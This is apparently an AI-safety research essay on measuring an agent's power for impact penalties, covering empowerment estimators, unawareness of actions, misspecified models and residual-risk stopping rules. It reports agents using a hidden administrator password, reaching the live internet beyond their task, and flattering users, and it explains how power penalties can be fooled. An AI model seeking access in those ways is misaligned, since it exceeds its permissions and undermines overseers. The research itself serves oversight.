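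According to *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024), an earlier algorithm, Skillset Empowerment, gives a tighter bound than its predecessors, but it has to evaluate many candidate sets of skills. The downward bias doesn't apply to every estimator, because some, such as the one in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), don't use such bounds.

The bound also holds only for the dynamics that the estimator samples. If the model that supplies them omits the cluster, both errors push the estimate down, but if it includes an option the agent doesn't have, the estimate can exceed the agent's true empowerment. The difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound, so a penalty that subtracts one from the other can be too low or too high.

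*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced EELMA, a method that also relies on subtraction. EELMA converts an agent's text observations and actions into vectors, then trains two scores for how well a later observation fits the present one, one with knowledge of the agent's action and one without. Each training objective is a lower bound on mutual information, but the final estimate is the average difference between the scores, so it need not be a lower bound. It can also be negative, which true mutual information never is. In small text games where the true values could be calculated directly, the rank correlations between those values and EELMA's estimates ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

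EELMA estimates *effective* empowerment, which is the information that the agent's actual choices carry about later states. It does not maximize over other ways of acting, so an option that the agent never uses adds nothing to the estimate, even if the agent knows about it. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, the estimate for one agent in a grid world fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The grid was the same, so almost all of the measured power depended on that instruction.

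The most relevant test for a power penalty involved a shopping site whose administrator password was on a hidden page. GPT-4o, given a memory of one previous step, found the credentials and logged in on 137 of 182 runs. EELMA scored typing valid credentials at 0.268 bits on average, and invalid ones at −0.094. It could therefore detect a gain in access without anyone having listed logins as something to watch for. But EELMA learns from records of what agents did, and GPT-4o-mini never managed to log in, so EELMA could not have learned from that model's records alone how much access the password gave.

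EELMA can also overstate control. In a customer-service test where three Qwen2.5 models completed only 3 to 7 per cent of retail tasks, the smaller models got the higher estimates. They made up invalid tool calls, and EELMA counted the resulting variety of error messages as influence. In a web-browsing test, the largest of the three got a high estimate on tasks set in a copy of Reddit because 40 per cent of its runs went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues consider that estimate inflated. It does overstate the model's skill at the task, but someone worried about power would want to know that the agent could reach the live internet.

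### Models that learn only what a task requires

Some world models lack an option because representing it never helped in training. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, and leaving some out can be a sensible use of limited capacity.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the *Bellman update* is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

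$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\; s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\big].$$

Two models are *value equivalent*, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. If none of the policies ever takes a particular action, a value-equivalent model can predict any effect for that action. Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies and functions rules out more models until only the true one is left. But if there are fewer independent policies than actions, adding functions alone cannot determine every action's effects.

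According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), value-equivalent models can leave out whatever is unrelated to the task, and can outperform conventional models of the same capacity. This is an advantage for planning, but a power penalty depends on how well the agent could do at other tasks. A model trained for filing may treat accounts with and without cluster access as the same state, because both are equally good for filing. Every auxiliary value computed from that model will then be the same whether or not the agent has cluster access.

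The measure may also err high. Training doesn't settle what the model predicts for an untried action, so the model may overestimate its effects. The definition implies that a designer could narrow the gap by also training the model on the auxiliary rewards, with policies that pursue them. This would take more capacity, and the model would still miss the cluster unless one of those policies used it.

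In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues examined a working system of this type. MuZero plays board and video games using a learned model that predicts rewards, values and its own likely moves, but not the next screen. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control problems and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and compared the models' predicted returns with the real ones. The predictions became less accurate as the policy being evaluated moved away from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero works despite this because its search favours moves its policy already rates as likely, where its model is more accurate. A power measure can't rely on this, since it has to evaluate policies for goals the agent isn't pursuing. He, Moerland and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction, and only for each task's own reward.

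### What a capable agent must already know

There is also a limit to how little a capable agent can know. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices.

Their goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest success probability possible in the real environment. If $P$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat P$ the recovered one, then

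$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, a tester finds how often action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ by giving the agent an either-or goal: take that action many times and reach $s'$ either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The agent's first move commits it to one alternative, showing which it can more easily achieve. As the tester raises $k$, the agent's choice switches at about the number of times $s'$ occurs.

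The theorem partly resolves the earlier worry about agents that store only Q-values or a policy, since a tester can extract an explicit list of transitions from such agents. Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered models had low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

But the theorem still allows a capable agent to have latent power, because the agent's world model may miss rare transitions. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound for a transition with probability 0.5 is about 0.07, which is informative. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, so the recovered probability could be zero. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a world model at all.

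Unawareness falls outside the theorem for a different reason. The theorem's condition compares the agent with the best policy in the real environment. An office agent that doesn't know about the cluster fails this condition as soon as someone asks it to run a job there, so the theorem doesn't establish anything about what the agent knows of the cluster, even if the agent is good at filing. The tester also has to name the action and the outcome in the goal, and can't do this for an option that nobody has thought of.

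Richens and colleagues mention a variant that suits a power penalty better. If the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its omissions. A tester would then have enough information to calculate modelled power, but would still not know true power.

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but requires $\delta$ to be below one half for agents that choose at random. Both papers take the set of actions as given and assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent shutdown.

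### Language models overrate their chances

A designer could ask a language model directly what it can do. Several studies have tested this by having models predict their success before attempting a task, and the models' errors were mostly overestimates.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Overconfidence decreased with general capability among the Claude models but showed no such trend among the Llama or GPT models.

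In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine work contracts in a row. Each contract paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and the model could decline it. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half, and ran 512 such sequences. On the ninth contract, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost nothing. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, which is some evidence that those probabilities reflect what guides their choices.

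The third experiment used 499 software-repair tasks. Models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and gave a new forecast after each one. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reasoned before answering did no better than the rest. Barkan and colleagues had switched reasoning off in the first two experiments because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025.

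*Blind Spots* (2026) also found that models overestimate their success. The models read descriptions of command-line tasks and predicted their own success before taking any action. On the easier of two benchmarks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, and by 38 points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but not by enough to match the drop in their results.

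Other work casts doubt on self-reports but does not find that models consistently overrate or underrate their abilities. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were comparatively unreliable guides to their performance. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how they would behave in nine evaluations, for example whether they would misuse a tool. A model's answers about itself were biased in its favour and predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about capable AI agents in general.

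The models' overconfidence counts against the claim that measured power is always lower than true power. If a designer took auxiliary values from these models' own forecasts, modelled power on the tested tasks would be too high. A better scaffold might make those forecasts accurate later, but they are overestimates with today's tools.

The studies don't show that unrecognized options are rare, because the researchers told each model what the task was. A model can overrate its chances at everything on a list and be unaware of something that isn't on it. If the office agent overrated everything it knew about by 30 per cent, it would value opening the account at 14.3, still less than half the true value of 30.

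This overconfidence would not make AUP more cautious either. It raises the value of waiting by the same proportion, from 10 to 13, so the penalty is $(14.3-13)/13 = 0.1$, as before. Overconfidence about what the agent can do without new resources is more dangerous. Suppose the agent knows that the account would bring the cluster and correctly values it at 30, but thinks it could do almost as well without the cluster and values waiting at 24. The penalty is then 0.25 instead of 2.0, and the agent opens the account.

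## Search for missing actions and estimate how many remain

The studies of overconfidence told each model what its tasks were, but nobody has a list of missing options. A tester has to try things, see what happens, and judge how much an unsuccessful search proves. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) works this out for an agent that knows it may be unaware of some of its actions.

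### Markov decision processes with an explore action

In a *Markov decision process with unawareness* (MDPU), each state has a set of actions that the agent can perform and a possibly smaller set that it knows about at the start. The agent can also always perform an *explore* action, $a_0$, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. The *discovery probability* $D(j,t)$ is the chance that the $t$-th attempt to explore finds a new action, given that $j$ actions remain to be found in that state and the previous $t-1$ attempts found nothing.

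The office agent might explore by reading a help page or trying an undocumented command. If running jobs on the cluster is the only action it is missing, then $j=1$. Finding the action adds it to the list, but the agent still has to try it to learn what it does.

The office agent in the earlier examples had no reason to look for a cluster, whereas Halpern and colleagues assume an agent that realizes its list of actions may be incomplete. In a test, the tester can make the agent aware of this possibility by telling it to explore.

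How $D$ changes with $t$ depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it as she rules out parts of the surface. Random tests from a fixed set of possibilities have the same chance of success every time. Halpern and colleagues expect the chance to fall for a mathematician looking for a proof, as she gets discouraged. It would also fall for an agent that tries its most promising ideas first.

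### What a fruitless search proves

Suppose exactly one option is missing. The probability that it is still hidden after $t$ attempts is

$$H(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1 - D(1,k)\big).$$

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of finding a missing action, the chance that 300 attempts all miss it is $H(300) = 0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. A search of that length that finds nothing is decent evidence that there was nothing to find.

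Now suppose the chance at attempt $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, so the first attempt has a 25 per cent chance, the second 11 per cent and the third 6 per cent. Each factor in the product splits into two fractions:

$$1 - \frac{1}{(k+1)^2} = \frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{k+2}{k+1}.$$

Neighboring fractions cancel, which leaves

$$H(t) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)} > \frac12.$$

The option has a 50.2 per cent chance of still being hidden after 300 attempts, and a 50 per cent chance of never being found. If the first 300 attempts fail, the chance of ever finding it is 1 in 302.

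If a tester starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that an option is missing, 300 failed searches in the first case, where each search has a constant 1 per cent chance of finding a missing option, would lower her estimate to about 5 per cent. In the second case her estimate would still be 33 per cent, and further searching could not lower it below a third.

### When near-optimal play can be learned

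Halpern and colleagues prove that the dividing line is whether the discovery probabilities add up to a finite number. *Near-optimal play* means that, for any margin $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ the designer chooses, the agent eventually earns within $\epsilon$ of the best possible average reward with probability at least $1-\delta$. If

$$D(1,t) < 1 \text{ for all } t \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t) < \infty,$$

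then no algorithm can guarantee it. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX can learn it. The impossibility result assumes that there are at least two states, that some action is missing, and that the maximum reward is higher than the agent can earn with the actions it knows. In a world with one state, the sum that has to be finite is that of $D(j,t)$, where $j$ is the number of missing actions.

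The result follows from two inequalities. Since $1-x \le e^{-x}$, the probability that the action is still hidden is at most $e^{-\sum D(1,k)}$, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If instead the sum is finite and every $D(1,k)$ is below 1, they all stay below some $b<1$. Then $1-x \ge (1-b)^{x/b}$ for every $x$ between 0 and $b$, so the probability is always at least $(1-b)^{\sum D(1,k)/b}$. The agent therefore has a positive probability of never finding the action, in which case it can't earn the reward that depends on it.

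The impossibility holds even if the agent knows how many actions exist, what its known actions do and how large the maximum reward is. A mathematician, for example, can know that a proof would be very valuable without being any closer to finding it.

Even when learning is possible, it can take too long. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, restate the condition for learning in polynomial time. It is possible if and only if there are constants $m_1>0$ and $m_2$ such that

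$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(1,t) \ge m_1 \ln T + m_2 \quad\text{for all } T>0.$$

"Polynomial" here means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states and actions, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and a few similar quantities. If the sum grows only like $\ln(\ln T)$, the time grows exponentially with $1/\delta$. The two cases differ in how much searching it takes to halve the probability that an option is still hidden.

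| Chance of finding the option at attempt $t$ | To halve the probability that it is still hidden | Can the agent learn near-optimal play? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Make 69 more attempts | Yes, in polynomial time |
| $1/(t+1)$ | Double the number of attempts | Yes, in polynomial time |
| About $1/(t\ln t)$ for large $t$ | Square the number of attempts | Yes, but in exponential time |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | Impossible, however many attempts the agent makes | No |

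For a power penalty, these results apply to each auxiliary reward separately. If an agent can learn near-optimal play for all of them, its modelled power will eventually be close to its true power. If the sum is finite, some latent power may remain however long the agent explores.

The results also assume that having more missing actions never makes it harder to find one. Halpern and colleagues give an example where that assumption fails. In it, $D(j,t)=1/(t+j)$, so the probability that $t$ attempts find nothing is $j/(t+j)$. If 2,700 actions are missing, 300 attempts will find none of them 90 per cent of the time. An agent that knows at most 100 are missing can put that probability at no more than 25 per cent, so an upper limit on the number of actions is very useful here.

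### How URMAX works

URMAX adapts an earlier algorithm, RMAX, in which the agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried enough will turn out wonderfully. It proceeds as follows:

1. Guess the number of states $N$, the number of actions $k$, the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ and the number of steps $T$ that a good policy needs before its average reward settles down.
2. Build a model in which every insufficiently tried action, including exploring, leads to a fictional state that pays $R_{\max}$ for ever.
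3. Follow the best policy in that model for $T$ steps, or until some action has had enough trials. The fictional rewards draw the agent toward whatever it knows least about.
4. After $K_1$ trials of an ordinary action in a state, replace the fiction with the observed results and plan again.
5. After $K_0$ trials of the explore action in a state, set its reward there to $-\infty$, so that the agent stops exploring there.
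6. If the agent finds more states, more actions or a higher reward than guessed, start again with larger guesses. Otherwise use the resulting policy for a long time, then raise all four guesses by one and repeat.

The number $K_0$ is the smallest $M$ for which

$$\sum_{t=1}^{M} D(1,t) \ge \ln\frac{4N}{\delta}.$$

The first inequality above then bounds the agent's probability of missing a discoverable action at $\delta/4N$. With one state, $\delta=0.05$ and a constant 1 per cent chance of discovery per attempt, $K_0$ is 439 attempts. With 100 states, it is 899 attempts in each state. If $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)^2$, the sum never reaches 0.65, so no number of attempts is enough.

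URMAX never stops, because the agent can't tell when its guesses are large enough. It also assumes that exploring does no lasting harm, but an office agent that tries undocumented commands may delete somebody's files, so a tester should let the agent explore in a copy of the office. The bigger obstacle is that URMAX needs $D$ as an input, and a tester rarely knows $D$.

### A robot searching for a way to walk

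Rong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid robot with 20 joint motors. The robot had to get from the center of an arena to its edge, five meters away. Each action was a sequence of four target positions for the joints, lasting about half a second, and it counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall. At the start, the robot could do little more than sit down.

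They ran three 24-hour trials. Two used brute-force search, with either two or three possible positions for each of six leg joints. The third used hints from a human expert, such as which way the joints should move and that the mirror image of a useful action was probably useful too. The expert also suggested finer settings for the ankles.

| | Brute force, two positions | Brute force, three positions | Expert hints |
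|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 17 million | 282 billion | 6.6 trillion |
| Useful actions found | 131 | 89 | 180 |
| Best average progress per action | 0.043 m | 0.068 m | 0.084 m |

The best gait, which went backwards, reached 0.084 meters per second, compared with the best known speed of 0.341 for this robot. Random sequences of actions produced no stable gait in 24 hours. A search that simply repeated each useful action found one that moved at 0.0058 meters per second.

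The comparison is rough because each condition had only one trial and the joint settings differed. Still, the robot had the same body in all three trials, and the hints helped it find twice as many useful actions as the finer brute-force search, in a space more than twenty times as large. Rong and colleagues also found that bad hints did worse than brute force. The probability of discovering an action therefore depends on the searcher as well as the environment, and a tester who changes the searcher needs to estimate it again.

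### Estimating what the search has not found

A tester who doesn't know $D$ can still learn something from the effects that have appeared only once. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) takes this idea from ecology and applies it to *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer runs huge numbers of generated inputs through other software to find faults. The tester wants to know how many behaviors he hasn't triggered, just as an ecologist catching insects in a forest wants to know how many species she hasn't caught.

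Suppose each probing episode shows one effect. After $n$ episodes, let $f_1$ be the number of effects that have appeared exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next episode will show a new effect is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 12 effects each appeared exactly once in 1,000 episodes, the estimated chance that another episode would show a new effect is 1.2 per cent. The order of the episodes was arbitrary, and only the 12 with a one-off effect would have shown something new if placed last. If $p_i$ is the chance that an episode shows effect $i$, the expected value of $f_1/n$ (here 12/1,000) is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which is the expected chance that an episode shows something absent from $n-1$ others.

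The estimate goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* presents it as a way to quantify the risk that remains after a test finds no vulnerabilities.

Böhme also uses an estimate of how many kinds remain. If $f_2$ effects have appeared exactly twice, the number still unseen is roughly

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

With 12 effects seen once and 4 seen twice, the estimate is 18 unseen effects. Together they have a 1.2 per cent chance of appearing in the next episode, so on average each would appear once in 1,500 episodes. Böhme recommends treating the estimate as a lower bound, because one rare discovery can lead to many others. A global survey of rain forests that skipped Madagascar would miss many species that live nowhere else. In an office, an agent that never found a particular password might likewise miss many effects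 that depend on it.

His worked example ran the popular fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library and counted the paths that execution took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to 8 in ten million, or one new path every 15 minutes.

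Judging only by the time since the last discovery would have led to the opposite conclusion, because AFL had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path at 12 hours, but only 31 seconds at 24 hours. The estimate of the total was less reliable. The 24-hour figures imply about 5,200 paths, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of a week.

When an episode can show several effects, the chance of seeing something new next time is better estimated from the number of episodes that contain a one-off effect than from the number of one-off effects, $f_1$. Lee and Böhme (2025) point out in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that $f_1/n$ then estimates the expected number of new effects, which is not a probability and can be above 1. In their example, a program's hundredth run enters a long, rarely used branch, which leaves 1,021 pieces of code that have run exactly once and makes $f_1/n$ equal to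 10.21. Only three of the runs contain any of that code, so the better estimate is 3 in 100. If the office agent's 12 one-off effects all occurred in three episodes, the chance of seeing something new next time is about 0.3 per cent, not 1.2.

On eight real programs, this correction cut the median error to a fifth. Without it, a tester who stopped when the estimated risk fell below a threshold would have wasted seven times as much testing time.

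### Why the estimate fails for a more capable agent

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every episode has the same chance of showing each effect. A searcher that learns from its discoveries breaks this assumption. AFL, for example, keeps any input that reached new code and makes variations of it, so nearby code becomes easier to reach. In Böhme's example, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 after nearly six hours, then rose sharply.

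Böhme initially found, in tests of six programs, that the resulting error shrank as testing went on. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the standard estimates put the risk of such searches far too low, and that reaching an engineer's target risk might take a test orders of magnitude longer. An agent that carries lessons from one probing episode to the next has the same problem.

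Replacing the searcher with a more capable agent makes the estimate even less reliable, because the new agent's chances of finding each action may be unrelated to the old agent's. Suppose that using the cluster takes three steps, and a weak agent gets each right one time in 50. It will succeed in an average of one episode in 125,000, so 1,000 episodes will almost certainly include no successes. A stronger agent that gets each step right four times in five will succeed in 51 per cent of episodes. The weak agent's record could give a good estimate of what that agent will do next and still be useless for predicting what the stronger one will do.

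Böhme says his estimates apply only within the fuzzer's *search space*, meaning the inputs it can generate. Likewise, if the weak agent has no tool for submitting jobs, it has zero chance of using the cluster, no matter how many episodes it runs.

It is safer to discard the weak agent's estimate and probe again with the stronger agent than to correct the estimate for the difference between them. If the stronger agent were at most $r$ times as likely as the weak one to produce each effect, its chance of showing something new would be at most $r$ times the old estimate. With $r=5$, an estimate of 1.2 per cent would become a limit of 6 per cent. But $r$ is 64,000 in the three-step example, and nobody can measure it for an effect that neither agent has shown.

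### A search procedure and a stopping rule

Böhme's evidence comes from fuzzers, and using the same statistics on AI agents is an extrapolation. The procedure below therefore uses the Good-Turing estimate only to decide when a final check is worth trying:

1. Make a copy of the working environment, with realistic accounts and permissions but no route to real systems.
2. Decide beforehand what counts as a new effect.
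3. Give the agent the tools and computing time it will have in deployment. Ask it to pursue each auxiliary goal in turn, and separately to look for things it can do that nobody has mentioned. Leave the penalty off, since an agent that pays for new options may have reasons not to look.
4. Add hints from people who know the system, and let other agents search too. Keep a separate count for each searcher.
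5. When the deployed agent's estimate is low enough to be encouraging, freeze the list of known effects. Reset the agent's memory and the environment before every episode, and run a fresh batch.

The results of the search depend on what counts as a new effect. If the log records a cluster job as "file activity", the job will look like something the agent has already done many times. If every differently worded error message counts as new, the search will never appear to finish. Böhme mentions a similar problem in biology, where even expert taxonomists were right only 60 per cent of the time when asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

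Software testers have several rules for when to stop. One example, from *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues), is to stop when a fuzzer reaches fewer than 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. Another proposal is to trust the estimate of the total only when the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The theorem supporting this proposal covers only the case where all kinds are equally common. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing the proposal.

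For a power penalty, the threshold should depend on how long the agent will work before the next check. If each episode has a 1.2 per cent chance of an effect that isn't on the list, the chance of at least one such effect over 200 episodes is 91 per cent.

Suppose instead that the agent will do 20 jobs before the next check, and the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance that at least one of them shows an unlisted effect. The chance per job then has to be below 0.26 per cent. If it were higher, 1,169 fresh episodes would show no unlisted effects less than 5 per cent of the time, so seeing none in that many episodes is good evidence that the target has been met.

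If the batch shows something new, the tester should add it to the list, recalculate the penalty and run a fresh batch. But someone who keeps trying will eventually get a clean batch by luck. To keep the total chance of a false pass below 5 per cent, the first batch should have 1,439 episodes and each retry about 270 more than the one before. If that is too many episodes to run, the designer can shorten the time between checks, which reduces the number of jobs and the required batch size in proportion.

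The rule assumes that real jobs are no more likely than probing episodes to reveal something new. This is plausible when the probing agent is actively looking, but less so if the real office contains things the copy lacks. The rule also treats all effects alike, even though a new way to sort folders matters much less than a cluster. If an unlisted option could be as serious as disabling the off-switch, a 5 per cent chance is too high, and the designer should restrict the agent's access directly.

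The tester's record should let someone else repeat the calculation and see when it has expired:

- the exact version of the agent, its instructions, tools, permissions and computing budget, since a change to any of them calls for new probing;
- how the tester chose the episodes, and whether the agent remembered anything between them;
- the rule for telling effects apart, and any part of the environment that the logs don't cover;
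- for each effect, how often it appeared, which searcher found it first and in which episode;
- the number of episodes that contained a one-off effect, and the size and result of every final batch, including the failed ones;
- the auxiliary values before and after each discovery, which show how much latent power the search uncovered.

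## Measure power when no available model is right

Searching can find an action that an agent has missed, but it doesn't help an agent that knows the action and has no model that could describe how it works.

Suppose an agent is learning about a lever that opens a door, and its models cover every fixed chance of success but nothing else. If the lever works at random 70 per cent of the time, the agent is merely uncertain and can learn the right figure from enough pulls. If there is a second lever behind a curtain, the agent is missing an action and has to search for it. If there is only one lever, and it works on every even time step and never on an odd one, the agent has the action and plenty of data, but none of its models is true.

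A class of models like this is *misspecified*. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, use the term when no single model in the class gives the right probabilities for every action. A power penalty compares two actions, so it can be wrong even when each action has a model that is right about it. Suppose the office agent has two models. One correctly puts the auxiliary value of opening the account at 30 but wrongly puts waiting at 25. The other correctly puts waiting at 10 but wrongly puts opening the account at 12. Both models, and any mixture of them, give a penalty of 0.2, but the true penalty is 2.0.

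### Beliefs settle on the closest model

A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each model, called its *prior*. After each observation it shifts probability toward the models that predicted the observation best, and the result is its *posterior*. If one of the models is true, the posterior normally concentrates on it. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that even if none of the models is true, under certain conditions the posterior still narrows to a limited set of them, which may have more than one member.

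Those models are the ones closest to the truth in *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If $Q$ is the true process, with probabilities $q$, and $Q_\theta$ is a model with probabilities $q_\theta$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{q(Y)}{q_\theta(Y)}\right].$$

It measures how much worse, on average, the model predicts each observation $Y$ than the true probabilities do. It is zero if the model's probabilities match the true ones.

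Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a version of Berk's result with a rate. Let $C$ be a closed set of models that leaves out the closest ones, and let $\rho_C$ be the extra divergence of the best model in $C$. After $t$ observations, the posterior probability of $C$ is at most

$$L\,e^{-t(\rho_C - o(1))},$$

where $L$ is a constant and $o(1)$ shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that the prior gives some weight to every part of a bounded set of parameters. It also assumes that the models' probabilities vary smoothly enough and don't differ too wildly from the true ones.

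The closest available model can still be far from the truth. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, an agent watches a fair coin but considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible probabilities of heads, and becomes certain of 0.6. If it considers only 0.25 and 0.75, the two models are equally wrong, and the agent forever alternates between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other. An auxiliary value that depended on heads would swing with the agent's beliefs, although the coin never changed.

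A more flexible class of models can have the same problem. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove a similar result for classes that no finite list of parameters can describe.

### The lever that works on even steps

The lever's results alternate, so they aren't independent draws and the theorem doesn't apply directly. But the posterior is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent pulls at every step and starts with 99 equally likely models, whose success probabilities are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. After an even number of pulls $t$, exactly half have worked, and the odds of a model with success probability $\theta$ against the one-half model are

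$$\big(4\theta(1-\theta)\big)^{t/2}.$$

The expression in brackets is below 1 for every $\theta$ except one half, so the odds shrink toward zero. The agent's probability for the one-half model rises from 1 per cent at the start to 8 per cent after 100 pulls, 25 per cent after 1,000 and 79 per cent after 10,000. If a designer made the penalty stricter whenever the agent was unsure, the penalty would therefore become less strict as the agent became more confident in a false model.

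Suppose one auxiliary reward is 1 if the agent opens the door with a single pull, made at a time of its choosing. Ignoring the discount for waiting a step, the modelled value is 0.5, but the true value is 1 because an agent that could represent the timing would wait for an even step and succeed every time.

Suppose the agent has one chance to take the key to the lever's room. Without the key, the agent can only ask a guard, who opens the door 40 per cent of the time. With $\lambda=1$, the modelled penalty for taking the key is $(0.5-0.4)/0.4=0.25$, and the true penalty is $(1-0.4)/0.4=1.5$.

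The agent's estimate of its empowerment can be too low or too high here. If it models pulling as opening the door half the time and not pulling as never opening it, its estimated one-step empowerment is $\log_2(5/4)$, or 0.32 bits. Its true empowerment is 1 bit on even steps and 0 on odd ones. The earlier argument that omissions can only lower a power measure assumed that the model was right about every policy it represents. That assumption fails here because the agent can represent the plan "pull on the next even step", but its models assign that plan the same 50 per cent chance of opening the door as a pull on any other step.

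### When the agent's actions choose its data

The agent's schedule also affects what it learns. If it tries the lever on every tenth step, starting with step 1, it will see only failures. It will then conclude that the lever is broken and may never try it again.

Dai and colleagues study this feedback in agents that use *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing a model at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true. In their setup, two models disagree about which of two options is better. If each model fits the data from its own favored option better than its rival does, the agent eventually settles on one of the models, possibly the wrong one. If one model fits better whichever option the agent takes, the agent settles on that model. If each model fits the data from its own favored option worse than its rival does, the agent never settles on either.

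The last case could make power hard to monitor. Suppose a job actually yields 10 on average, whether the agent runs it on the cluster or locally. One model predicts 20 on the cluster and 8 locally, and the other predicts 4 on the cluster and 14 locally. If the agent believes the first model, it uses the cluster and gets about 10, which is closer to 4 than to 20. It then switches to the second model, works locally and again gets about 10, which is closer to 8 than to 14, so it switches back. Its modelled value per job keeps moving between 20 and 14 while its true power stays the same. Dai and colleagues expect that this switching is less common with large model classes and that the agent's beliefs usually narrow to one or a few models.

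Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same theory to language models. They argue that a model that can't tell approval from accuracy flatters its users, whose approval then seems to confirm that flattery is correct. They tested six model families and claim that safe behavior depends more on a model's prior beliefs than on the size of rewards. The tests covered flattery, made-up answers and deception, but not power.

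As a remedy, they propose designing the agent so that it can't represent beliefs that would justify unsafe behavior. That could conflict with a power penalty. If the designer removes the belief that an account can run jobs, the agent has less reason to seek out the account, but the account can still run jobs, and the penalty no longer counts that option.

### Why an agent can't hold a complete model of its world

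*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that every real agent is in this position to some extent. An agent is part of its world, so a complete model of the world would have to cover every detail of the agent, including the model itself. That self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

The standard theory avoids the problem by assuming an agent larger than its environment. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, considers every computable environment but is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore does not consider any world containing another AIXI.

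An agent may also have the right rules but be unable to work out what follows from them. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*. The office agent might have the job scheduler's full source code but not have worked out that its account can submit jobs. It would need more computation to discover this, rather than more data.

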